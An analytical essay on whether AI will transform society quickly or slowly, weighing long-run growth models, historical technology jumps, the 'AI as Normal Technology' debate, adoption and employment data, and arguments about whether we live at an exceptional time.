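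A forecaster who looks at how long steady growth has lasted gets a much higher number. Growth of a few per cent a year has continued for about two centuries, or roughly twenty decades in which it could have ended and didn't. Laplace's rule gives it a 1-in-22 chance of ending in the next decade. Reapplying the rule after each further decade of growth gives a 25% chance of it ending within the next seven. Neither number deserves much trust, but the gap between them shows that the limit is very weak evidence about when growth will end.

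A gradual slowdown would also largely fit the level zero view. If growth fell from 2% to 1% over the century, people could go on working for wages and electing governments much as they do now. Only explosion and collapse plainly contradict the view. Its defenders can therefore accept Karnofsky's whole calculation and expect stagnation, but they can no longer treat steady growth as a permanent condition that needs no explanation.

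Karnofsky uses the growth argument to weaken the presumption that nothing so large could happen soon, not to date the arrival of AI. In 2021, in *The Most Important Century*, the series to which the essay belongs, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Those figures rest mainly on a separate method that compares the computing needed to train AI with estimates based on brains and evolution.

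### Growth that speeds up

Economic growth looks steady partly because most charts start late. Karnofsky charts the world economy twice from the same data. On the chart that starts in 1950, which has a logarithmic scale, the line is nearly straight. On the chart that starts in 5000 BC, it steepens until it is almost vertical. Someone extending the short chart would expect growth to continue at a few per cent a year, but the long one suggests that the growth rate itself will rise.

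Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, extends the long one. In its simplest form, his model makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

$$\frac{\dot{y}}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

Here $y$ is world output, $\dot{y}$ is how fast it is increasing, $s$ is a constant, and $B$ measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If $B$ is zero, the economy grows at a fixed percentage rate. From estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman gets a $B$ of about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling then takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Roodman adds random shocks, which could prevent this but hardly ever do. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

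Roodman reads the result as a hint that output may increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the system may collapse if growth destroys something it needs. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. Economic theory gives him some support. A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Better ideas raise output, which for most of history fed a larger population. This loop easily produces acceleration, whereas the standard models produce steady growth only if the economist builds it in. Roodman finds the steady growth of the last two centuries harder to explain than acceleration. Output per person in the United States has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth there fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%.

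The equation has a bad record, though. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The date has passed without incident. By 2020 the population was growing only about 1% a year, largely because richer families have fewer children, which broke the loop that had sped up growth. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the explosion and thought that social or biological limits would hold the population in check. On that reading, he was making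 the same point as Karnofsky, that the trend couldn't last.

World output is also growing more slowly than the curve implies. Without the random shocks, the time left before the explosion is $1/(B \times \text{growth rate})$. An explosion 28 years after 2019 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but by Roodman's figures output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. The early data are also very weak. In a comment on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman doubted that sophisticated mathematics could reveal more about them than an informal discussion could.

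In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, with rapid changes between them. He fitted two models to estimates of world output over two million years. One adds the modes together, and the other, which he prefers, allows the change between modes to be sudden or gradual.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple model | Doubling time, preferred model | Doublings of output, preferred model |
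|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

(The simple model also needs a mode with a 58-year doubling time between farming and industry, which is hard to match to anything in history.)

In the preferred model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If another mode arrives with a similar speed-up, the economy will double about every two weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, though dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by the speed-ups he cites there, 60 to 250 times, gives three weeks to three months. He thinks only something that replaced human labour could have such an effect, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.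 People take decades to raise and educate, while a factory could produce machines with the same skills as fast as buyers wanted them.

Two changes of mode are a very small sample. Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data that ended in 1900. The simple model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Both were less accurate about dates. One way of timing the next mode puts its arrival in 1976 or 1996, and others put it between 2032 and 2162. The preferred model also has industry overtaking farming in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. Like Roodman's equation, it predicts more growth than the world has had.

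Growth rates have twice risen more than a hundredfold, so "growth rates stay the same" summarizes history poorly. A level zero futurist can fairly point out that the acceleration may be over. But if growth did come in modes, as Karnofsky allows in *A note on historical economic growth*, we can't tell from two centuries of industrial growth whether a still faster mode is possible, since growth had been steady for several thousand years under farming before industry sped it up.

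### Sudden jumps in technology

There are better data on particular technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the old rate happened at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine raises it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

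| Largest jump found | Number of trends (out of 38) |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 15 |
| At least 100 years, and clearly off the earlier trend | 12 |

Ten events caused all the jumps in the last row. They include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. AI Impacts chose these trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the numbers are closer to an upper bound than an average.

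Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that a trend in this collection had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump. The chance over thirty years is about 3%, so a forecaster looking at a single technology should usually bet against a jump. If the 38 trends were independent, the chance of at least one jump among them in thirty years would be about two in three.

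Most of the jumps barely changed how people lived. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Some important inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin didn't produce one in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. After the invention of the printing press, the output of books began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, and the faster rate mattered more than any jump. But changes in rate often accompanied jumps. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Since smooth growth can remake a society and a large jump can leave it much as it was, the number of jumps is only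 weak evidence for or against the level zero view.

Forecasters could also have foreseen some jumps by tracking the right quantity. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and they got faster only slowly. Aeroplanes were improving much more quickly but couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When they could, the record speed rose about fourfold in one flight. The range and speed of aircraft had been rising for sixteen years, but a forecaster who studied only crossing times had as little warning as one who studied only hospital beds in February 2020.

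### Has life changed since Rome?

Whether these trends produce "a different world" depends on what one measures. In 2013, the opening post of a LessWrong forum discussion, *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, described a business-as-usual century in which daily life stays more or less the same, and suggested that reference classes favour it. One commenter replied that the centuries since ancient Rome had been nothing like that. World population is about 20 times as large and output per person about 20 times as high, so total output is about 400 times as large. Most Romans were farmers who grew their own food, and most people now do work that was rare or didn't exist then. The commenter wrote that for conditions to stay the same from here, "the pace of progress has to collapse".

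The post's author thought these measures missed the point because people get used to better conditions and end up about as happy as before. The author concluded that human experience hasn't changed fundamentally in thousands of years. Another participant tried to reconcile the two views by suggesting that losing a child probably felt the same to a Roman parent, but far fewer parents now go through it. Others doubted that the feelings were the same. They argued that friendship used to include defending each other against violence, and that a medieval peasant who inherited a trade could hardly have imagined a city dweller starting a fourth career.

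The commenter's best point was that the author's standard for fundamental change seemed inconsistent. The author accepted that superhuman AI, human extinction, or a cheap, safe drug that kept people happy for long periods would be a fundamental change. But if a twentyfold rise in income doesn't count, it is hard to see why the inventions of smarter people or machines should, since smarter humans would still eat, have sex and use language.

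Someone can consistently believe that only feelings matter and that feelings never change, but this belief is nearly useless for planning because it fits almost any future in which humans survive. It would have been true, in its own terms, for a Roman farmer whose descendants work in offices, yet it would not have helped him decide what to teach them. The level zero view is a stronger claim about jobs, mortgages and governments, and the material record since Rome counts against it over long periods.

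### Where trends bend

People who extend trends have failed too, often by picking one trend and ignoring the rest. *Generalizing from One Trend*, a LessWrong post, gives several examples. Fiction of the 1980s showed Japanese corporations ruling the world. The 1999 book *Dow 36,000* predicted that American shares would soon be worth several times as much, shortly before the market crashed. Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts extended population growth but left out food production, which grew even faster. One commenter defended simple projections by citing Tetlock's research, and another thought the Dow forecast was reasonable except for its confidence. The index did not pass 36,000 until 2021.

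Trends also run into limits, which forecasters call saturation. The usual model is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, in which the growth rate falls as the quantity $y$ approaches a ceiling $K$:

$$\text{growth rate} = r\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its original rate $r$, so early data look exponential and contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. The ceiling has to be estimated from something else, such as the size of the US economy in Steinhardt's Tesla example. He makes a similar calculation for the computing used in the largest AI experiments, which grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018. At that pace, their cost would have matched the world's entire spending on computer hardware in six or seven years. By 2022 the records suggested that growth had slowed to about a doubling each year. But Steinhardt also thinks people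 tend to underestimate how long trends last, and that growth often continues at a slower pace instead of levelling off.

In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, a novelist argues more broadly against straight-line extrapolation, because few things in biology or human culture change at a steady rate for long. Deer that reach a new island, for example, multiply quickly and then level off as they use up its resources. He thinks Moore's law, the steady shrinking of the parts on computer chips, is just the straight middle of an S-curve. Many such processes run at once, at different speeds and often against each other, so he concludes that prediction comes down to studying history and then guessing.

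If he is right, the level zero view has the same problem, because a forecast of no change is also a straight line, just a flat one. Saturation also doesn't usually return things to where they started. The deer population levels off when the island is full, well above the few animals that swam ashore. To defend the level zero view, one has to show that a trend will bend before it changes much, not just that every trend bends eventually.

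Herman Kahn, whose forecasts in *The Year 2000* had a mixed record, thought simple extrapolation and historical examples were still the two best forecasting methods available. In an essay from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he founded, he wrote that journalists who merely extended trends had often predicted better than skilled scientists and engineers. He argued that experts know the obstacles but can't yet know the solutions, or they would already be using them, so they dismiss innovations that a less expert person simply assumes will come. Kahn therefore counted the current rate of innovation as part of the trend.

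Kahn thought extending trends required judgment. If a country's economy has grown 2% a year for a long time but 6% a year for the past decade, the forecaster must choose which rate to extend, and the choice depends on what caused the change. Kahn also wanted forecasters to work out why and when a trend would level off. He expected world population and output to do so mainly because richer, more urban and better educated people would choose to have fewer children and eventually to work less. He gave little weight to famine or shortages of raw materials. Population growth has slowed for roughly the reasons he gave, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

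## The case that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did

Even if AI keeps improving quickly, work and government may take decades to change, because people first have to turn the new abilities into products, learn to use them and reorganise their firms and laws. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out this position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote it as an alternative to forecasts of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

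### Four stages and their speed limits

By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things at once. AI is a tool today, it will probably remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully see, and people should treat it as one that they can control. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. The forecast of slow change comes from dividing the path from laboratory to society into stages:

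| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Large language models | Experiments, and lessons from real use |
| Innovation | Companies build products with them | A code editor with built-in AI | Making a capable model reliable |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | People making simple apps for themselves | Habits and learning |
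| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations adapt | Software made to order for each user | Changes to firms, norms and laws |

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies the essay's stages to law. The next large language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion requires many law firms to adopt the tool. A better model directly speeds up only invention. Firms still have to check the tool's citations, decide who is liable for its errors and perhaps stop billing by the hour.

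The later stages take longest where mistakes can kill people. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* notes in its summary of the essay that many working systems still use decades-old statistical methods. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed treatment for sepsis, so its predictions partly repeated what doctors already knew. Prospect mentions the pair's other standard example, self-driving cars, whose developers have to find rare and dangerous situations on real roads and can't let the cars learn by crashing.

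The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of how adoption speed differs between sectors. Coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics. These delays are much shorter than "decades", but they only cover the time until a tool is in wide use, and hospitals may need far longer to reorganise around it.

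If AI does harm mostly through how people deploy it, governments have time to respond and many places to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. For instance, they would counter AI-written phishing emails by improving email filters instead of relying on every model to refuse to write such emails. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They oppose drastic measures, such as keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies, because they think these would worsen the inequality and concentration of power that they expect from an ordinary powerful technology.

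### How factories took up electricity

The historical model for this argument is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in a 1990 paper that tried to explain why computers had spread widely without raising measured productivity. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to the paper, sets out his timeline. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached about half some twenty years later. The effect on productivity came only in the early 1920s, roughly forty years after the first power stations opened.

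The delay came mainly from the design of factories, not from the motors. A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts and pulleys carried the power from the shafts to machines packed closely around them. Cal Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email* that owners at first fitted electric motors into this arrangement, often by swapping the steam engine for one big motor, which saved little. The large gains came from putting a small motor on each machine, which made the shafts unnecessary. Buildings could then be lighter and have a single storey, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. But this usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still made money.

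In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the surge in American productivity in the 1920s. They also give weight to changes in the labour market and in management, and they compare the United States with Britain, where electrification took a different course. The delay before the surge therefore depended partly on American wages and management, and it may not carry over to AI.

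Other episodes suggest different patterns. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison, but he would give equal weight to the great boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by radical new technology, and to the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. There is some evidence that the delays are getting shorter. According to a 2025 article in the IMF's magazine, productivity gains from information technology were larger and came faster than those from steam, and society has become better at using new technologies.

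It is also unclear when AI's forty years would begin. They would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, in 2052 if counted from the neural network breakthrough of 2012, and would have ended in the 1990s if counted from the first AI programs of the 1950s. Electricity, steam and computers also all belong to what Hanson calls the industrial growth mode, so a reference class of these technologies includes no change to a faster mode.

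*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move from AI's gradual effects to its continuity with earlier technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is "normal", although an unusual technology could also arrive gradually at first. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the slow start as proof. Both sides would predict a slow start, so observing one can't do much to settle which of them is right.

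### Why it is not the level zero view

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity changed what people did after dark, how they stored food and where they worked.

Narayanan later made the point more strongly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, where he called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI uses the same scale. So Narayanan expects transformative AI too, and the dispute with people who forecast an upheaval is about how fast it will come and whether humans will stay in charge.

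Narayanan and Kapoor agree with a level zero futurist only about who will make the decisions. They expect jobs to change radically, with people spending more and more of their work supervising AI, but they expect people and organisations to remain in control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these are separate claims with separate arguments. A reader can accept that the economy will change slowly and still doubt that people will keep control of AI.

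The pair caused some of the confusion themselves. The word "normal" suggests that nothing important is happening, and they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. When people who expect rapid change ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. A level zero futurist would make the same two-year forecast. But when asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario, whereas a level zero futurist would say that the world will still look like today. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

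Their argument also doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Interest in their essay rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, which they found strange, because they argue that society will change slowly even if AI improves quickly. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's confidence in their view. Each new AI capability weakens the level zero view but not theirs, which can be tested only with evidence about how people use AI.

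### How fast people are taking up AI

The simplest objection is that AI is already spreading unusually fast. ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its launch. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), 39.4% of American adults under 65 used generative AI within two years of that launch, nearly double the share who used a personal computer three years after it came out. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) reports that the internet took around five years to reach levels of use that AI reached in two.

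Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can now give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this shows only that they could use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The chart of ChatGPT's first two months mostly recorded curious people trying something new, and over the following year the number of users apparently only doubled, to 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the chart's usual comparisons, because social networks are of little use until one's friends join and Spotify was invitation-only at first.

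AI use looks much smaller when measured in hours rather than users. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared the 40% of American adults who used generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of users also depends on how the question is worded. The Anthropic report states that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. But in a Pew survey from late 2025, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites, only 21% of workers said that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email may well report using AI at work but not say that AI does some of their work.

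Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on this point, at least for 2025. But hours of use were low partly because the systems couldn't yet do long tasks alone, so low use in 2024 or 2025 is weak evidence of how much people will use much more capable systems. The share of workers using AI also doubled in two years, which is fast by historical standards, even if use was light at the start.

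### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

A stronger objection concerns AI more capable than today's. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI might fit itself into an office the way a new employee does, by reading old files, asking colleagues and learning on the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the "diffusion crux". Believers in rapid diffusion think such systems could solve their own deployment problems, though they accept that today's AI can't. They can also accept that electrification was slow, because they expect delays to shrink only when the technology can do the adapting.

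Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario *AI 2027*, argues along these lines in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes both the slow diffusion of advanced AI and the existence of strict speed limits on its progress. (*AI 2027* appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and describes AI that automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.)

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on how fast AI changes society lie outside the AI system, so a better system won't remove them. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation and other constraints keep the slow parts slow. In law, competition can cancel out the gains, since a lawyer who drafts twice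 as many motions faces an opponent who does the same.

The logic of bottlenecks has a simple form. If AI makes a share $p$ of a process $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four to find the molecule and eight for trials and approval. AI that found the molecule instantly would cut the total to eight years, a speed-up of 1.5 times, and making the AI better at that step could not shorten it further. If AI could handle work that takes up 90% of the time, the limit would be a tenfold speed-up. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how much of the process AI will be able to handle.

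That share isn't fixed, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say it is. In November 2026 they started a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study bottlenecks and how to reduce them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use the same example of drugs. They accept that clinical trials are the obstacle, then ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles. If their organisation succeeds, AI will spread faster than their historical model suggests.

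### What the two sides agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor settled part of this dispute with the people they were arguing against. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and three authors of *AI 2027* list eleven points of agreement. The first two matter most here. AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", and strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence. The text defines the strong kind as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.)

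The second point implies that the objection about self-adoption is right if a system that learns new tasks better than people arrives soon. When AI automates one task today, people can move to another, but such a system would learn to do that task better than them too.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the two positions, had already called this the central question. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to grow out of long feedback between AI systems and the real world, which would limit its speed. *AI 2027* argues that AI companies could build it largely by automating their own research. At the time, three of its authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

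Their forecasts for the next few years were hard to tell apart. All five thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and might still fail in 2029 at something as simple as booking a flight on an ordinary website. They thought the world of early 2029 would probably still look basically like that of 2025. The text grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, one of the *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. An uneventful few years would therefore be poor evidence for either side. They would not vindicate a level zero futurist, because people who expected superintelligence had predicted the same thing.

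### AI inside AI laboratories

The usual barriers to adoption are weakest at AI companies. Their staff are keen to use AI, their work is already on computers, no regulator has to approve changes to their internal software, and they can change how they work without waiting for customers. If AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI (a loop called recursive self-improvement), its abilities could advance very far before hospitals and banks had absorbed even the current models.

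There are early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's software. He also describes an estimate that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. With substantial uncertainty, it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. On those figures, AI added about 0.8 years of progress in one year. Salvaggio is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, and notes that Anthropic withheld the evidence METR had found most useful.

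Narayanan answers this line of argument in a comment on a chart from Anthropic that shows how much of its work AI now does. He separates several steps that are often conflated: handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, and self-improvement and an "intelligence explosion". None of these guarantees the next. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, he writes, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects something similar in research, with people doing the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed down.

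METR's estimated doubling of the rate of progress is more than the moderate gain that the comparison with software suggests, and it fits better with his later steps. An explosion would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. A one-off doubling doesn't meet that condition, and we can't tell from one year's figure whether progress is speeding up in that way.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have also tested AI agents on open-ended research, where the quality of the work can't be checked automatically. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the leading agents' papers. This is weak evidence for slow progress, because it concerns the models of mid-2026 and Narayanan himself says such limits might disappear soon, so he leaves them out of his main argument.

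The pair's position shifted over these eighteen months. They barely mentioned self-improvement in the 2025 essay. In the September 2025 guide, they said that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because outside bottlenecks would remain, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He still denied that any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, would be a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. This shift is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it makes the forecast conditional, so anyone who cites it as a reason to expect slow change has to say how likely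 they think the discontinuity is.

### Young workers and the speed of change

If AI is changing society slowly, employment records should show small effects confined to a few groups. The most detailed American evidence roughly fits that description. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

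They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

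The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people; the number who left changed little. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it as a helper.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they describe a pattern and don't prove its cause. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms, or account for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so any decline that began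 much earlier must have had another cause, at least at first.

The growth of the gap shows no sign of accelerating. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, having grown by an average of 0.47 percentage points a month since November 2022. Over the next eleven months it grew by about 0.36 points a month. Fortune (2026), using figures up to April 2026, put the pace at roughly half a point a month throughout. But even at the slower rate, the gap would reach 40% by about the spring of 2031, and a forecast of no change made in July 2025 would have been four points too low within a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such projection and say that they don't know whether the pattern will speed up, level off or reverse.

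Employment is also a late indicator. A firm that stops hiring because of AI keeps most of its existing staff, so its headcount falls slowly even if the decision is sudden. The effect shows first among people aged 22 to 25, because everyone leaves that age group within four years and only new recruits can replace them. Stable employment among older workers therefore fits both slow diffusion and the early years of a much faster change. Payroll records don't show changes in what people do within the same job, which is the kind of change Narayanan and Kapoor mostly expect. The records also contain no information about the next generation of AI systems, which is where the two sides disagree most.

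## Whether it is implausible that we live at an exceptional time

A level zero futurist can argue that a forecast of a great turning point in our lifetime should start with a very low prior, which is the probability a person assigns before considering the specific evidence. Humans have lived through thousands of generations, most of which saw no such turning point, and many people who thought they were living at one were wrong. Anyone who expects one in their own lifetime therefore seems to be claiming a remarkable coincidence.

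### A hundred years out of three hundred thousand

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer directs this argument at the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to cause an enormous revolution soon. DeBoer assumes that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and will last another 50,000, which he considers conservative. If Harari lives to 100, his life will cover "about .33%" of human existence. DeBoer thinks it is a very bad assumption that this short period is special. In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans don't observe the universe from a privileged place, and deBoer wants people who write about AI to assume that they don't live in a privileged time either.

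He doesn't rule out that we live at a special time, but he calls it an extraordinary claim that needs "extraordinary evidence", partly because people naturally overestimate the importance of their own period. He also argues that progress has slowed since about 1970, and that plumbing, electricity and the germ theory of disease changed life far more than the iPhone did. He thinks people looking back in 25, 50 or 500 years will almost certainly not see the 2020s as a turning point.

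In a later post, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer lists people who expected the world to be transformed. A Xhosa girl in southern Africa convinced her community that killing their cattle would drive out the British, and a famine followed. Leading scientists expected the Human Genome Project to change human life, but deBoer considers its results underwhelming. He concludes that the best bet is that tomorrow will be more or less like today.

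This record is good evidence that a person's sense of living at a turning point means little, since people have had that sense in every period. It is much weaker evidence against an argument based on growth statistics. Predictions of human extinction had to fail for anyone to be here to count them, so we can't infer from their failure whether the risk was large or small. And it is much safer to assume that tomorrow will resemble today than that the next thirty years will, because small yearly chances of a break with the past add up.

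### Years, people and inventions

Scott Alexander replied in September 2024 with *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He points out that 100 years is 0.033% of 300,000, not 0.33%, which makes deBoer's number even smaller. His main objection is that deBoer treats every century as equally likely to contain the event. That is right for asteroid strikes, but new weapons that could end civilisation were much more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in the century after 184,500 BC. Alexander thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, only 41 years before he wrote, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack.

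Other events depend on how many people are alive. To estimate the chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive now, one should count people instead of years. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation, estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. Almost 8 billion of them, or 6.8%, were alive that year. This share is about 200 times deBoer's corrected 0.033%. DeBoer himself gives the share as 7%, but only to show that people exaggerate how much of humanity is alive today.

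The count is rough because no population records exist for more than 99% of the human past. PRB assumes a population size and a birth rate for each period, such as 80 births a year per 1,000 people until AD 1. An article in Scientific American, which uses a shorter human history, gets about 93 billion by one method and more than 140 billion by another. The 8.2 billion people alive today would be about 9% or 6% of those totals, so the uncertainty makes little difference here. The share is larger over a long lifetime than at a single moment. By PRB's figures and projections, about 13% of everyone born by 2050 will have been alive at some time between 1950 and 2050.

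But these percentages leave out everyone born later, whereas deBoer's 300,000 years include 50,000 years of future. PRB expects about 135 million births a year until 2035. If that rate lasted for 50,000 years, the people alive in 2022 would make up only about 0.12% of all humans. So counting people raises the prior a great deal only if future people are left out. Alexander admits that he doesn't know how to deal with this. His 7% measures how surprised we should be to find ourselves in the last generation, not the chance that this generation is the last.

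For inventions, Alexander thinks the right measure is technical and economic progress. During deBoer's lifetime, world output tripled from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year. In absolute terms, that is two-thirds of all the growth there has ever been, but it is about 20% on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. After also considering productivity, Alexander estimates a 15% chance that the most exciting advance in history so far would fall in deBoer's lifetime. There have been two changes on the largest scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles this to about 30% for another one in our lifetimes.

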